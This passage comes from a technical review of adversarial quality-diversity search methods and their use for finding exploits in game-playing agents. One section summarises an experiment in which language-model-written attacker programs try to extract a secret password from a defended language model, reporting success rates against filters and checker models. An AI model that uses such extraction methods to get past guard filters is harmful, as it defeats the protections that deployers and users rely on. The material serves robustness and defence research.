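5. Freeze these Red solutions as the tasks for Blue, and swap sides.

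Within an archive, all solutions have faced the same frozen opponent, so their scores are comparable. Pooling in step 4 loses this advantage because it compares scores earned against different opponents.

GAME reuses what each side has already found instead of starting each archive empty. It plays the new tasks against the old ones and uses the results to place the old ones in their side's next archives. With 100 new tasks and 100 old ones, this takes 10,000 games. Replaying all 25 elites from each of 100 archives against the 100 new tasks would take 250,000 games, more than the 100,000 in a whole generation.

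In two of the three test games, the descriptors come from video. CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with text, turns frames of each contest into a list of 2,560 numbers. A grid with that many dimensions would have far too many cells, so GAME fixes the number of cells and lets their centres move.

Suppose the descriptor is a single number and the centres are at 1, 2 and 6. A new solution at 9 is 3 away from the nearest centre, more than the smallest gap between two centres, so GAME makes it a centre and removes the one at 2 because it crowds the others. A solution at 2.5 would then be 1.5 from the nearest centre, less than the smallest remaining gap of 3, so GAME would store it only if it beat the elite in that centre's cell.

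The most detailed test used Parabellum, a battle game in which each side's 160 units all follow one evolved set of rules. Anne and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm three times for 20 generations, then played the best solutions from every version against one another. GAME's solutions ranked significantly above those from versions that ignored scores, started each archive from nothing, or used simpler descriptors, such as the positions of the units.

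The solutions were not significantly better than those from a version that kept only one solution per task, though that version's results varied more between runs. That version still trained against up to 100 opponents at a time, so the comparison tests only the effect of variety within each archive.

CLIP descriptors also gave higher coverage than unit positions did. But Anne and colleagues measured coverage with CLIP too, which favours the versions that used CLIP in their search.

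In one of the three runs, the two sides may have adapted to each other. The share of Red solutions that attacked the weakest enemy archer rose from 0% to 40% over 16 generations, and the share of Blue solutions that healed archers rose from 1% to 30% over nearly the same period. Neither tactic became common in the other two runs.

In the other two games, the baseline for GAME is a one-sided search that plays the same number of matches against fixed opponents. In the wrestling game, soft robots built from a five-by-five grid of blocks compete to stay nearest the centre of an arena, and the fixed opponents are random robots. In a simulator of the card game Hearthstone, the solutions are decks of 30 cards, and the fixed opponent is a standard deck. The deck descriptors are the average and the spread of the cards' mana costs.

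| Game | Coverage, one-sided search | Coverage, GAME | Matches between the elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestling | 42.5% | 38.8% | GAME significantly stronger |
| Card decks, ten comparisons | 61.5% to 71.5% | 27.3% to 38.3% | GAME significantly stronger in seven, no significant difference in three |

In both games, the method with higher coverage produced weaker opponents. A wrestling robot that is already faster than a slow random opponent gains nothing from more speed, so the one-sided search did little to favor faster robots. GAME's opponents got faster, so its robots had to get faster too. In the card game, GAME also had less room for variety, because it divided 1,000 cells among 50 tasks and often stored similar decks for several of them. Its QD-scores in that game were about half those of the one-sided search, even though its decks won more matches.

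### Choosing opponents by tournament

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, changed how GAME chooses its tasks. The original choice in step 4 can favour an elite that scored well only because its opponent was easy. It also treats descriptors from contests with different opponents as if they were comparable. The two new methods first play every elite against every old task. Suppose that four cats have chased the same three mice:

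| | Mouse 1 | Mouse 2 | Mouse 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Cat B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Cat C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Cat D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

*Ranking* describes each cat by the order of its results against the mice, from best to worst. A and B both do best against mouse 1 and worst against mouse 3, while C and D do the opposite. *Ranking* groups cats with similar orders and selects the cat with the highest average result from each group, here B and C.

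*Pareto* treats each mouse as a separate objective and favors cats that no other cat outdoes against every mouse. It would drop D, because C does better against every mouse, but keep both A and B, because A does better than B against mouse 1.

Both methods compare rows in a table of results, as the gamescape bonuses do, so they also miss differences that would appear only against a kind of mouse not yet discovered.

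Anne and colleagues also proposed six measures for comparing sets of solutions. To compute the measures, they pool the final sets from all the methods and play them against one another. The table applies the measures to rock-paper-scissors, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a loss as 0, with rock, paper and scissors as the pool of opponents.

| Measure | What it records | Rock and paper | All three |
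|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Largest share of opponents that any one member beats | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Elo score | Best member's place in a rating that gives more credit for beating strong opponents | Depends on rival sets | Depends on rival sets |
| Robustness | Highest worst-case score of any one member | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | Share of the groups of similar rankings that the set fills | Depends on rival sets | Depends on rival sets |
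| Expertise | Score of the set's best reply to the opponent it handles worst | 1/2 | 1 |
| Adversarial QD-score | Fewest opponents needed for every member to lose at least once | 2 | 3 |

Robustness comes closest to exploitability, but it considers one member at a time. A population containing all three actions has a robustness of 0, even though no opponent can exploit an equal mixture of them. Expertise assumes that the player knows the opponent before choosing a reply.

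The experiments used three games: Pong, a fast cat chasing a slower but more agile mouse, and two pursuers chasing two evaders around an obstacle. Small neural networks controlled the players, and each method had 20 runs. The tournament for choosing tasks took 50,000 games per generation, so Anne and colleagues gave methods without a tournament the same number of extra search games. The table shows median results for the chasing sides. "Descriptor" is GAME's original method, and "Random" picks elites at random.

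| | Ranking | Pareto | Descriptor | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats: win rate | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Cats: coverage | 58% | 56% | 48% | 55% |
| Cats: expertise | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Cats: robustness | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Pursuers: win rate | 48.0% | 45.2% | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| Pursuers: coverage | 52% | 44% | 54% | 55% |
| Pursuers: expertise | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
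| Pursuers: robustness | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A score above 0.5 means that the chasers caught everyone. With Ranking, the cats' expertise was 0.81, so the set had a cat that could catch each mouse in the pool, and even the hardest mouse to catch lasted only about two of the five seconds. With the original method, at least one mouse escaped every cat in the set. When Anne and colleagues used Ranking to pick the final sets for all the methods, the runs that had used it throughout still had the highest expertise among cats and pursuers, so Ranking's lead did not come only from the final selection.

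Choosing opponents by their visual descriptors was overall no better than choosing them at random. Coverage was also a poor guide to performance, even though it now measured differences in results instead of appearance. Random choice gave the pursuers the highest coverage, but no pursuer in the set caught both evaders in at least one pair. In Pong, the original method and random choice had the highest coverage on the left side but lower win rates than Ranking and Pareto.

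Robustness hardly changed. It rose from 0.35 to 0.40 for cats, and for mice it was 0.17 with Ranking and 0.18 with the other methods. Even the most robust cat in a typical Ranking run therefore let at least one of the pool's 4,000 mice escape, and a mouse trained specifically against that cat might do even better.

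## Can a learned model decide which differences count?

GAME takes its descriptors from a network trained on pictures and text, so its designers did not have to decide which features of a battle mattered. Most quality-diversity algorithms look for variety only in features that someone picked by hand. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, give the example of a robot pushing an object. If the descriptor is the object's final position, a push that bounces it off two walls counts as the same behaviour as one that slides it straight to the same spot. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) still lists the need to define features in advance as a key limitation of traditional quality-diversity algorithms.

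A learned model can choose the features instead, but its choice depends on what it learns from.

### Compressing a record of behaviour

*Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) introduced AURORA, an algorithm that learns its descriptors while it searches. In one task, a robot arm pushes an air-hockey puck. AURORA starts with random movements and records the puck's position at 50 moments during each one, which gives 100 numbers per movement. It then learns to compress each record to two numbers, which serve as the descriptor.

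The compression can use *principal component analysis*, which keeps the combinations of measurements that vary most, or an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress the full record and rebuild it. After searching for a while, AURORA retrains the compressor on everything in the archive, recalculates all the descriptors and stores the movements again, keeping only the better of any two whose descriptors are now similar.

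Learned descriptors have no fixed scale, so retraining can change how far apart two behaviours seem. Grillotti and Cully therefore adjust the minimum distance *d* between stored solutions to keep the archive near a chosen size *N*:

$$d\leftarrow d\,\big(1+K(|\mathcal{A}|-N)\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the current number of solutions and *K* is a small constant. If *K* is 0.00001 and the target is 10,000 solutions, the distance increases by 2% when the archive holds 12,000, which makes it harder for new solutions to qualify.

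To measure variety in the puck's routes, Cully divided the table into 100 squares. For each square where a puck stopped, he counted how many squares pucks had crossed on the way there. AURORA with an autoencoder scored about the same as a search that used the puck's final position, and AURORA with principal component analysis scored slightly higher. In *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full State Trajectories*, Grillotti and Cully later found that AURORA taught a simulated robot to reach different places, use its legs in different ways and perform half-rolls. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) extended unsupervised skill discovery to physical robots.

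These robots had no opponents, and a compressor may discard a detail that matters for beating an opponent. Suppose the record of each blocker in You Shall Not Pass contains its distance from the finish line, spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres, and the bend of its elbow, spread evenly from 0 to 1 radian. The variances are 8.33 and 0.083. If the two are unrelated, a one-number descriptor from principal component analysis captures 99% of the variance by keeping the distance and ignoring the elbow.

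If the runner falls only when the elbow is bent in a certain way, the descriptor puts harmful and harmless blockers in the same cell. A harmful blocker would take the cell once found, because it scores higher, but nothing would push the search to try different elbow positions. Measuring the elbow in degrees would reverse the result, so the designer's choice of units still matters.

The choice of what to record also affects which differences a learned model can detect. In one of Grillotti and Cully's tasks, the record was a single picture of a six-legged robot, taken from above at the end of its walk, so two different walks that ended in the same pose would have looked the same.

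### Learning from judgements of similarity

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, object that unsupervised descriptors capture how current solutions vary, which may not be the variety that leads to better ones. Their method shows a judge three solutions and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the judge picks the second, training reduces

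$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the descriptors of the three solutions, *D* is the distance between two descriptors, and *m* is a chosen margin. The loss is zero once the second solution is closer to the first than the third is, by at least the margin. The method keeps collecting judgements during the search, because judgements of random early solutions may not suit the better ones found later.

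In one test, a robot arm had to reach as many positions as possible. The table shows the share of positions covered by all solutions found during the search and by those left in the archive at the end.

| Source of descriptors | All solutions found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| AURORA, best of four versions | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Judgements of random solutions only | 62.7% | 34.1% |
| Judgements throughout the search | 77.3% | 59.9% |
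| True position of the arm | 79.5% | 79.5% |

A program simulated the judge by comparing the arm's true positions, which were also used to score the results. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a feature the judge already uses, but not that people would pick useful features. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns descriptors from human preferences and, like Ding and colleagues, measures success by how well the solutions match those preferences.

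People looking for an agent's weaknesses may judge opponents by the wrong features, since a dangerous fallen blocker can look much like a harmless one. A designer could instead have a program count two opponents as similar when the agent fails against them in the same way, but some of the agent's failures must already be known for the program to learn from them. Cully describes an earlier, related method that learned descriptors from behaviours that had succeeded on training tasks. In new mazes, these descriptors outperformed hand-picked ones.

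### Opponents written as code

A language model has read about many strategies that no search has yet produced. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, use such a model both to write new opponents and to decide whether they are new. (A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data, here a language model.) Each policy is a short Python program, and each side of the game has its own archive. The quality-diversity version works as follows:

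1. Pick one policy from each side and play them against each other.
2. Show the language model both programs, the result and some similar programs from the archive, and ask for a policy that differs from all of them. Have the model correct the new program until it runs.
3. Convert the program into a *text embedding*, a list of 64 numbers that another model assigns so that similar texts get similar lists.
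4. Find the stored programs with the closest embeddings, and ask the language model whether the new program is truly different from them.
5. If the answer is yes, add it. If not, play the new program and its single nearest neighbour against the opposing archive and keep whichever does better.

The last step applies the MAP-Elites rule of comparing similar solutions with each other, but without a grid. Dharna and colleagues compare this version with three others.

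| Version | Request to the language model | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | Write something different | All new kinds, and the better of two similar policies |
| Novelty-only | Write something different | All new kinds, however weak |
| Vanilla | Improve on the current policy, given its results | The latest policy on each side |
| Open-loop | Write a new policy, without seeing results | The latest policy on each side |

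### A chase between two cars

The first test, Car Tag, is a chase on an unbounded plane. The pursuer is faster but turns in wide curves, while the evader can change direction instantly. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. Each version used GPT-4o to write 250 policies per side, starting each side from one simple program. Dharna and colleagues repeated the experiment three times.

The programs used methods from many parts of computer science. Some pursuers searched through possible future moves or evolved a heading by trial and error, and one evader learned from rewards during the chase. The best evaders used a simpler method, estimating where the pursuer would go next and moving away from that point.

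To measure variety, Dharna and colleagues compressed all the embeddings to two dimensions and divided the map into 625 cells. The quality-diversity and novelty-only versions filled significantly more cells than the other two, but did not differ clearly from each other.

However, the novelty-only version had trouble producing strong evaders. In a tournament between each version's best policies and some human-written ones, the champion evaders from the novelty-only and open-loop versions were weak, while those from the quality-diversity and vanilla versions matched the best human-written evader. Only the quality-diversity version had strong champions on both sides, but statistical tests could not rule out chance as the reason for the ranking.

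The quality-diversity version also had the highest average QD-score, which rewards both filling cells and winning. The lead was statistically significant for evaders but not for pursuers. Even the open-loop version wrote good pursuers, and Dharna and colleagues suspected that Car Tag was too easy a test because textbooks and public code already contain many ways to control a pursuer.

### A password game with seven defences

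The second test, Gandalf, is a game in which an attacker tries to get a secret password from a language model. Each of the seven levels protects the password differently. An attacker program sends one message, reads the reply and makes one guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 300 attackers for each version. The table gives the median success rates of the attackers found, over four runs.

| Level | Defence | Quality-diversity | Novelty-only | Vanilla | Open-loop |
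|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Weak instruction to keep the secret | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Word filter on replies | 70% | 25% | 70% | 15% |
| 4 | Second model checks replies | 70% | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| 5 | Word filter on messages | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 6 | Second model checks messages | 90% | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| 7 | All four checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

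It clearly helped to see results, since only the open-loop version, which did not see them, failed at levels 5 and 6. Rewarding novelty helped less consistently. The novelty-only version did best at level 4, but at level 3 it did much worse than the vanilla version.

No program passed level 7, which combines the checks from levels 3 to 6. The archives contained specialists for each check, but methods that worked against checks on messages tended to fail against checks on replies, and vice versa. Dharna and colleagues explain that to produce a program that passes, the language model would need to see all the relevant specialists at once and combine them without breaking any. This is unlikely when the prompt contains a policy's nearest neighbours, because specialists for different checks may be far apart in the archive.

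Dharna and colleagues expect more capable models to pass level 7, and models have become much better at writing code since this experiment.

The map of embeddings again predicted success poorly. The quality-diversity version had a significantly higher QD-score than the others. Tests found no clear difference in QD-score between the vanilla and open-loop versions, although only the vanilla version passed levels 5 and 6. With four runs per version, such tests can easily miss real differences.

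Dharna and colleagues also had each version write new defences, starting from levels 3 to 6. Every new defence had to answer six harmless questions, so that it could not win by refusing everything. Within ten attempts, every version had defences that stopped all 18 of the strong attackers chosen for the test. Even the open-loop version did this, so success didn't require a varied archive. However, the attackers could not adapt to the new defences.

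### How dimensionless is it?

Dharna and colleagues call their quality-diversity version the first "dimensionless" MAP-Elites algorithm. Nobody lists the features in advance, and the language model can draw on ideas that no stored policy contains, whereas AURORA learns only from behaviour it has already produced. This improves on a grid of speeds and distances, but the algorithm still has ways of deciding what counts as new.

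The language model compares a new program only with its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. If an equivalent program has a distant embedding, it is left out of the comparison, and the language model may accept the copy as new. The language model's judgements of what is interesting also depend on its training and on the prompts, which suggest some strategies. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the two models set an upper limit on the number of dimensions, but they consider the range of concepts vast because the models were trained on so much text.

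A more serious limitation is that both novelty checks compare the programs' code rather than their behavior in the game. Suppose one pursuer steers straight at the evader, while another searches through hundreds of possible turns and nearly always picks that same heading. Their programs look very different, but the evader faces nearly the same chase. Conversely, changing one plus sign to a minus could make a pursuer drive away from the evader, even though the code is almost identical.

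Coverage based on code is hard to interpret. The paper includes a comparison with a search that randomly changed numbers, operators and other small parts of programs. After 100,000 rounds, the pursuers filled only 4 of the 625 cells and the evaders filled 2. Dharna and colleagues see this as a failure to explore, and the programs did play badly. But programs with the same structure and different numbers could have similar embeddings even if they move differently.

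They left out a comparison with reinforcement learning because its policies would not differ in their code. A neural network's behaviour depends on its learned weights, so an expert policy and a beginner policy can run on the same program. An embedding of that program would be the same for both.

Core War provides some evidence that different code can lead to similar play. Digital Red Queen's winners had increasingly similar results, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as pressure towards a single general-purpose behaviour. In Car Tag, sample matches show pursuers and evaders following varied paths, so some of the variety in the code affected play, but the coverage figures don't measure how much of it did.

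### Showing the model more than the latest opponent

A language model can also write new policies for PSRO without any measure of diversity. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), PSRO still computes an equilibrium of the population's payoff table, but Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the next best response as a program. The prompt contains the opponents' code or a description of how they play. The model may write one program, revise it up to ten times while it is losing, or propose changes for AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs.

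The main test was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 rounds, with one point for each win and minus one for each loss. Choosing at random is safe but cannot exploit an opponent who follows a pattern. After 20 iterations, Hennes and colleagues tested each method against 43 human-written programs, most of which followed an exploitable pattern.

| Method | Average score | Loss to the worst opponent |
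|---|---|---|
| One program, no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| One program, opponents described | 130 | 67 |
| Repeated rewriting, code of five opponents | 160 | 38 |
| AlphaEvolve, opponents described | 51 | 25 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −109 | 423 |

Information about opponents barely changed the single-program method's average score, but it reduced the worst loss from 614 points to 67. AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss but a much lower average score. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents lose their weight in the equilibrium, so the search concentrates on strong ones and learns less about exploiting the weak.

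They attribute overfitting to the choice of opponents in the prompt. The equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest policy, just as it puts all its weight on paper when the population contains only rock and paper. If the prompt includes only opponents above a minimum weight, it may therefore contain just one, and the language model may write a program that beats that opponent but loses to others. Including the five highest-weighted opponents, however small their weights, gives the model a more varied set to prepare for.

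The results partly support this explanation. The table shows the loss to the worst of the 43 programs for each choice.

| Method and input | Top five | Minimum weight | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, code | 38 | 183 | 83 |
| Rewriting, descriptions | 185 | 137 | 32 |
| One program, code | 96 | 110 | 221 |
| One program, descriptions | 94 | 111 | 67 |

Including the top five worked better than the minimum-weight rule in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference was large. Leaving out the filter worked best with descriptions, which are shorter than code. Results varied widely among the five runs of each method, and Hennes and colleagues did not separately test whether the programs had overfitted to the latest opponent.

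This approach needs no diversity bonus or weight. The language model's input includes varied opponents, but the score still comes from playing against the equilibrium mixture. The approach can also put variety inside a single policy. The program with the highest average score, 238 points, ran 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and gave the most influence to those that had recently been right. That score would have placed it between second and third in the competition that many of the test programs came from.

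The worst loss to 43 fixed programs is only a lower bound on exploitability. The second test, 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, used three opponents: one that always called, one that folded whenever it could, and one that played close to an equilibrium. The AlphaEvolve method lost 4.4 points per match to the near-equilibrium player, while PSRO with a neural network lost 58.4. But that player does not adapt to an opponent's mistakes, just as choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability gains nothing on average against someone who always chooses rock.

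## How can a population look fully diverse and never meet an exploit?

Every method so far requires choosing which differences count. In a real game, it is hard to tell how well that choice matches the exploits, because nobody has a full list of them. A made-up game with one known exploit is small enough to work out exactly.

In this game, an attacker makes ten moves against a fixed victim. Each move is either normal (N) or one of two deviations (A or B), and every deviation loses the attacker 0.01 points. The sequence ABBABAABBA reaches a state where the victim blunders, which earns the attacker 1 point, for a total of 0.90. Any other sequence with *k* deviations scores −0.01*k*.

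An exact best response would play the winning sequence immediately, but a learner has to find it by trial and error. It won't find it by following the score alone, because each deviation before the tenth makes the result slightly worse.

### Entropy

Uniform random play has the highest possible entropy at every move, ln 3 (about 1.10), but it reaches the exploit once in 3^10 = 59,049 games on average.

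Consider a population of three policies, where one always plays N, one always plays A and one always plays B. The population earns the same entropy bonus as random play and has the highest trajectory diversity possible for three policies. Yet it never finds the exploit, however many games it plays.

Randomness also hinders a policy that has already learned the path. If it picks the right move 90% of the time, it completes the ten-move sequence in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of games. At 50%, it succeeds about once in 1,024 games. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) reports a similar trade-off in experiments. More entropy led to faster coverage of the states up to a threshold, but policies with too much entropy did not learn to reach distant rewards.

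### Distance from earlier policies

Suppose the population contains only a policy that plays normally except for a 1% chance of each deviation. Under the policy distance that Yao and colleagues use, a new policy earns a bonus of about 4.6 for each state in which it deviates. Even with a small weight, this bonus exceeds the payoff lost by deviating. But 2^10 = 1,024 paths consist entirely of deviations, and all of them are maximally novel, though only one is the exploit.

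A search that keeps adding novel paths does not work through all 1,024, at least if novelty is the number of moves in which a path differs from the nearest one already kept. The first addition can be any path. The second must be its mirror image, with A and B swapped at every move, because no other path differs from the first in all ten moves.

The chance that one of these two paths is the exploit is 1 in 512. If neither is, the exploit differs from its nearest neighbour in at most five moves, while 22,050 other paths differ from their nearest neighbours in six and are therefore more novel at this point. None of those paths can be the exploit, because they all contain at least two normal moves. The search may return to all-deviation paths later.

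### Differences in payoff

A bonus based on the table of results uses even less information. Against this victim, the normal path scores 0 and any losing path with ten deviations scores −0.10. Once the population contains one of each, its gamescape covers every score from −0.10 to 0. All other losing paths score within that range, so their response diversity is zero.

The exploit's response diversity would be 0.81, but a learner receives that bonus only after it finds the exploit. Adding victims to the table doesn't help if they all punish deviations equally and none blunders.

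### An archive with every cell full

Suppose MAP-Elites uses the number of deviations as its descriptor, which gives eleven cells, from 0 to 10. The archive starts with the all-normal path. Each trial changes one randomly chosen move of a stored path to one of the other two options. The search fills all eleven cells after about 222 trials on average. The path in the cell for 10 deviations is equally likely to be any of 1,024 candidates.

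At this point, the archive stops changing because all losing paths in a cell have the same score, so none can replace another. The search can still find the exploit if the exploit is one change away from the stored ten-deviation path. The chance that the exploit is that path or one of its ten neighbours is 11 in 1,024. In the other 99% of runs, the search never finds the exploit, even though archive coverage is 100%.

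*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies a version that also accepts ties. The stored paths then drift at random, and in this game the search would find the exploit after roughly 20,000 trials.

Now suppose the descriptor is the number of *correct* deviations, meaning moves that match the exploit. If the best path so far has *j* correct moves, cells 0 to *j* are full. The search picks the highest of them with probability 1/(*j* + 1), picks a wrong move with probability (10 − *j*)/10, and corrects it with probability 1/2. The average number of trials needed to reach the exploit is therefore

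$$\sum_{j=0}^{9}\frac{20(j+1)}{10-j}\approx 444$$

The first correct move takes 2 trials on average and the last takes 200. With twenty moves instead of ten, the total would be about 2,200 trials, whereas random play would need 3.5 billion games.

| Descriptor | Trials to fill all eleven cells | Trials to find the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deviations | 222 | Never, in 99% of runs |
| Number of correct deviations | 444 | 444 |

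So the less useful descriptor fills its archive twice as fast. And only someone who already knows the exploit can count correct deviations.

Bossek and Sudholt prove a general result of this kind for strings of *n* zeros and ones. If the descriptor is the number of ones, MAP-Elites fills every cell in time that grows no faster than *n*² log *n*, however the strings are scored. But finding the best string within a cell can take exponential time.

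When a string's score depends only on its number of ones, filling all the cells also finds the best string. Bossek and Sudholt warn that the proof of this fails if zeros and ones swap meanings at some positions. Someone who counts deviations in the ten-move game has a similar problem, because they don't know which positions need A and which need B.

A real search has also filled an archive without solving the problem in many of its cells. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites in their easiest maze, using the directions a robot faced as the descriptor. Most runs scored at least 93% of the maximum QD-score, but three scored 77%, 66% and 41%. Those three runs had filled all 1,024 cells, but many cells held robots that never left the dead end around the start. In two harder mazes, every method that used only this descriptor was worse at finding solutions than a search that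 rewarded only closeness to the goal.

### When novelty leads to an exploit

For novelty to help, the descriptor must follow progress towards the exploit. *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the descriptor space. The effect on the ten-move game depends on the descriptor:

- If it is the whole path, 1 trial in 59,049 finds the exploit, the same as random play.
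- If it is the number of deviations, 1 trial in 11 lands in the last cell. If all paths in that cell are equally likely, 1 trial in 11,264 finds the exploit.
- If it is the number of correct deviations, 1 trial in 11 finds it.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that a descriptor should treat two solutions as the same if their descendants have similar chances of success. Counting deviations fails this test because it puts paths with very different chances in the same cell. A path with ten deviations, nine of them correct, has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming the exploit with its next change, while a path with ten wrong deviations needs at least ten changes.

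Kistemaker and Whiteson tested the idea with a point that had to travel from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. Folding the grid along the diagonal between the two corners merges squares that are equally far from the goal, and this cut the average search from 63,440 trials to 27,427. Folding it along the other diagonal merges just as many squares, but the goal then counts as the same place as the start. Only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within two million trials.

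Runs also failed when the descriptor included irrelevant features. With the positions of three other points that were unrelated to the task included, 29 of 70 runs failed. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

In some problems, though, a search can measure its progress without knowing the answer. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) studies set cover, the problem of choosing the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item on a list. MAP-Elites, using the number of items covered as its descriptor, provably finds a solution close to the best that any efficient algorithm can guarantee. An attacker usually cannot measure progress this way, because it cannot tell how close a victim is to an unknown blunder.

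Pugh and colleagues suggest two signs of a good descriptor: solutions in the same cell have similar scores, and the best scores in neighbouring cells are close. In the ten-move game, the number of deviations shows both signs until someone finds the exploit, because every known path in a cell has the same score and the scores in neighbouring cells differ by only 0.01. The signs can therefore mislead when the available scores don't reflect the exploit.

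The search must also keep intermediate steps that score worse, so its cells must be narrow enough to separate them. Suppose the archive counts correct deviations but has only three cells, for 0 to 4, 5 to 9, and 10. The all-normal path has the best score in the first cell. A path with any single deviation scores 0.01 lower and falls in the same cell, so MAP-Elites discards it and never gets past the first step. Kistemaker and Whiteson saw a milder version of this on their grid. When a point could move up to three squares at a time, merging blocks two squares wide did no harm, but merging blocks five squares wide made the search significantly slower.

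*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) gives more recent evidence that novelty alone is a poor guide, drawn from evolutionary searches in which language models propose new solutions. The novelty of those solutions did not predict the final result, but frequent improvements did, and good runs typically made many small ones. The ten-move game offers no small improvements, so a search can't make progress that way.

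### What the example leaves out

In the ten-move game, every sequence of moves leads to a different state, so the attacker can face 29,524 situations. In many real games, different sequences lead to the same state. *Deep sea*, a test problem in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), resembles the ten-move game but has this feature. An agent moves down a square grid, going left or right at each step. In the version that *ISL* (2019) describes, each step to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that always goes right gets the reward.

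Random exploration needs about $2^N$ games on an $N \times N$ grid. But the grid has only $N^2$ states, and an agent that explores them systematically could need as few as about $N$ games. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a basic learner could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 games. A method that seeks out actions whose value is uncertain solved a grid of depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs, with a million games per run. The ten-move game has no such shortcut, and even an explorer that never repeated a path would need about 29,500 games on average.

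The example also leaves out generalisation between similar states. A neural network that blunders in one state will often blunder in similar ones, so an exploit may work in many variations. If the victim blundered whenever at least eight of the ten moves matched the sequence, 201 paths would work, and random play would find one about once every 294 games. The attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained found their exploits through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no diversity bonus. They would have been very unlikely to succeed if each win had required one exact sequence of hundreds of movements.

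A real victim may also show signs of trouble before it fails, such as stumbling before it falls. If the score reflects those signs, a learner can use it to work toward causing the failure.

A designer can sometimes skip the moves that lead up to an exploit by starting play close to it. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, search for weaknesses in a football-playing agent by choosing where the players and the ball start. MAP-Elites alters these positions and keeps those where another policy outperforms the agent by the widest margin. In the ten-move game, random play that started after eight correct moves would need nine games on average to find the exploit. However, a designer can create positions that no opponent could bring about in a real match.

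The example is too easy in other ways. The victim always responds the same way and doesn't learn, and the attacker has only three options per move. If the victim trained during the search, it might change its responses before the attacker had assembled all ten moves, and the stored paths might no longer lead to a blunder.

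## Has diversity-driven search found failures in strong trained agents?

Real agents' mistakes are often easier to find than the one in the ten-move game. Quality-diversity algorithms have found such mistakes in a football-playing program, language models and robots. Most of these searches looked for situations the agent handles badly rather than opponents that beat it.

### Bad positions for a football team

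Samvelyan and colleagues tested their method, MADRID, on TiZero, a strong agent that controls ten players in Google Research Football while the simulator controls the goalkeeper. Lin, Huang and colleagues (*TiZero*, 2023) trained it for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs. It first trained from positions close to the opposing goal, then played full matches against a growing pool of its own earlier versions, most often those it had trouble beating. In tests against other strong programs, it won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%.

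MADRID searches over starting positions for the 20 outfield players and the ball. It compares TiZero with 51 *reference policies*, which are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots. MAP-Elites creates each new position by taking a stored position and moving the players and the ball by small random amounts. To score a new position, MADRID runs eight games from it, four with a reference policy against TiZero and four with TiZero against itself. Each game ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, while a full match lasts 3,000 steps.

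The score is an estimate of TiZero's *regret*, meaning how much better the reference policy does than TiZero would in its place:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta)=V_\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V_\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

Here θ is the starting position, $\pi_R$ is the reference policy and $\pi_T$ is TiZero. *V* is the average result for the first-named side, counting 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. If the reference policy scores in three of its four games and TiZero scores in one of its four, with no other goals, the regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The formula resembles exploitability, but it uses one reference policy instead of a best response, so the true regret is a lower bound on what an opponent could gain from that position.

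The descriptor is the ball's position, which falls into one of 160 cells on the pitch. Each reference policy has its own grid, so the archive can hold 8,160 positions.

In about 90% of the positions found, a reference policy that is weaker overall did better than TiZero. Reference policies scored about 70% of the time, and most of the other games ended without a goal. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger weaknesses than early ones, and the bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training.

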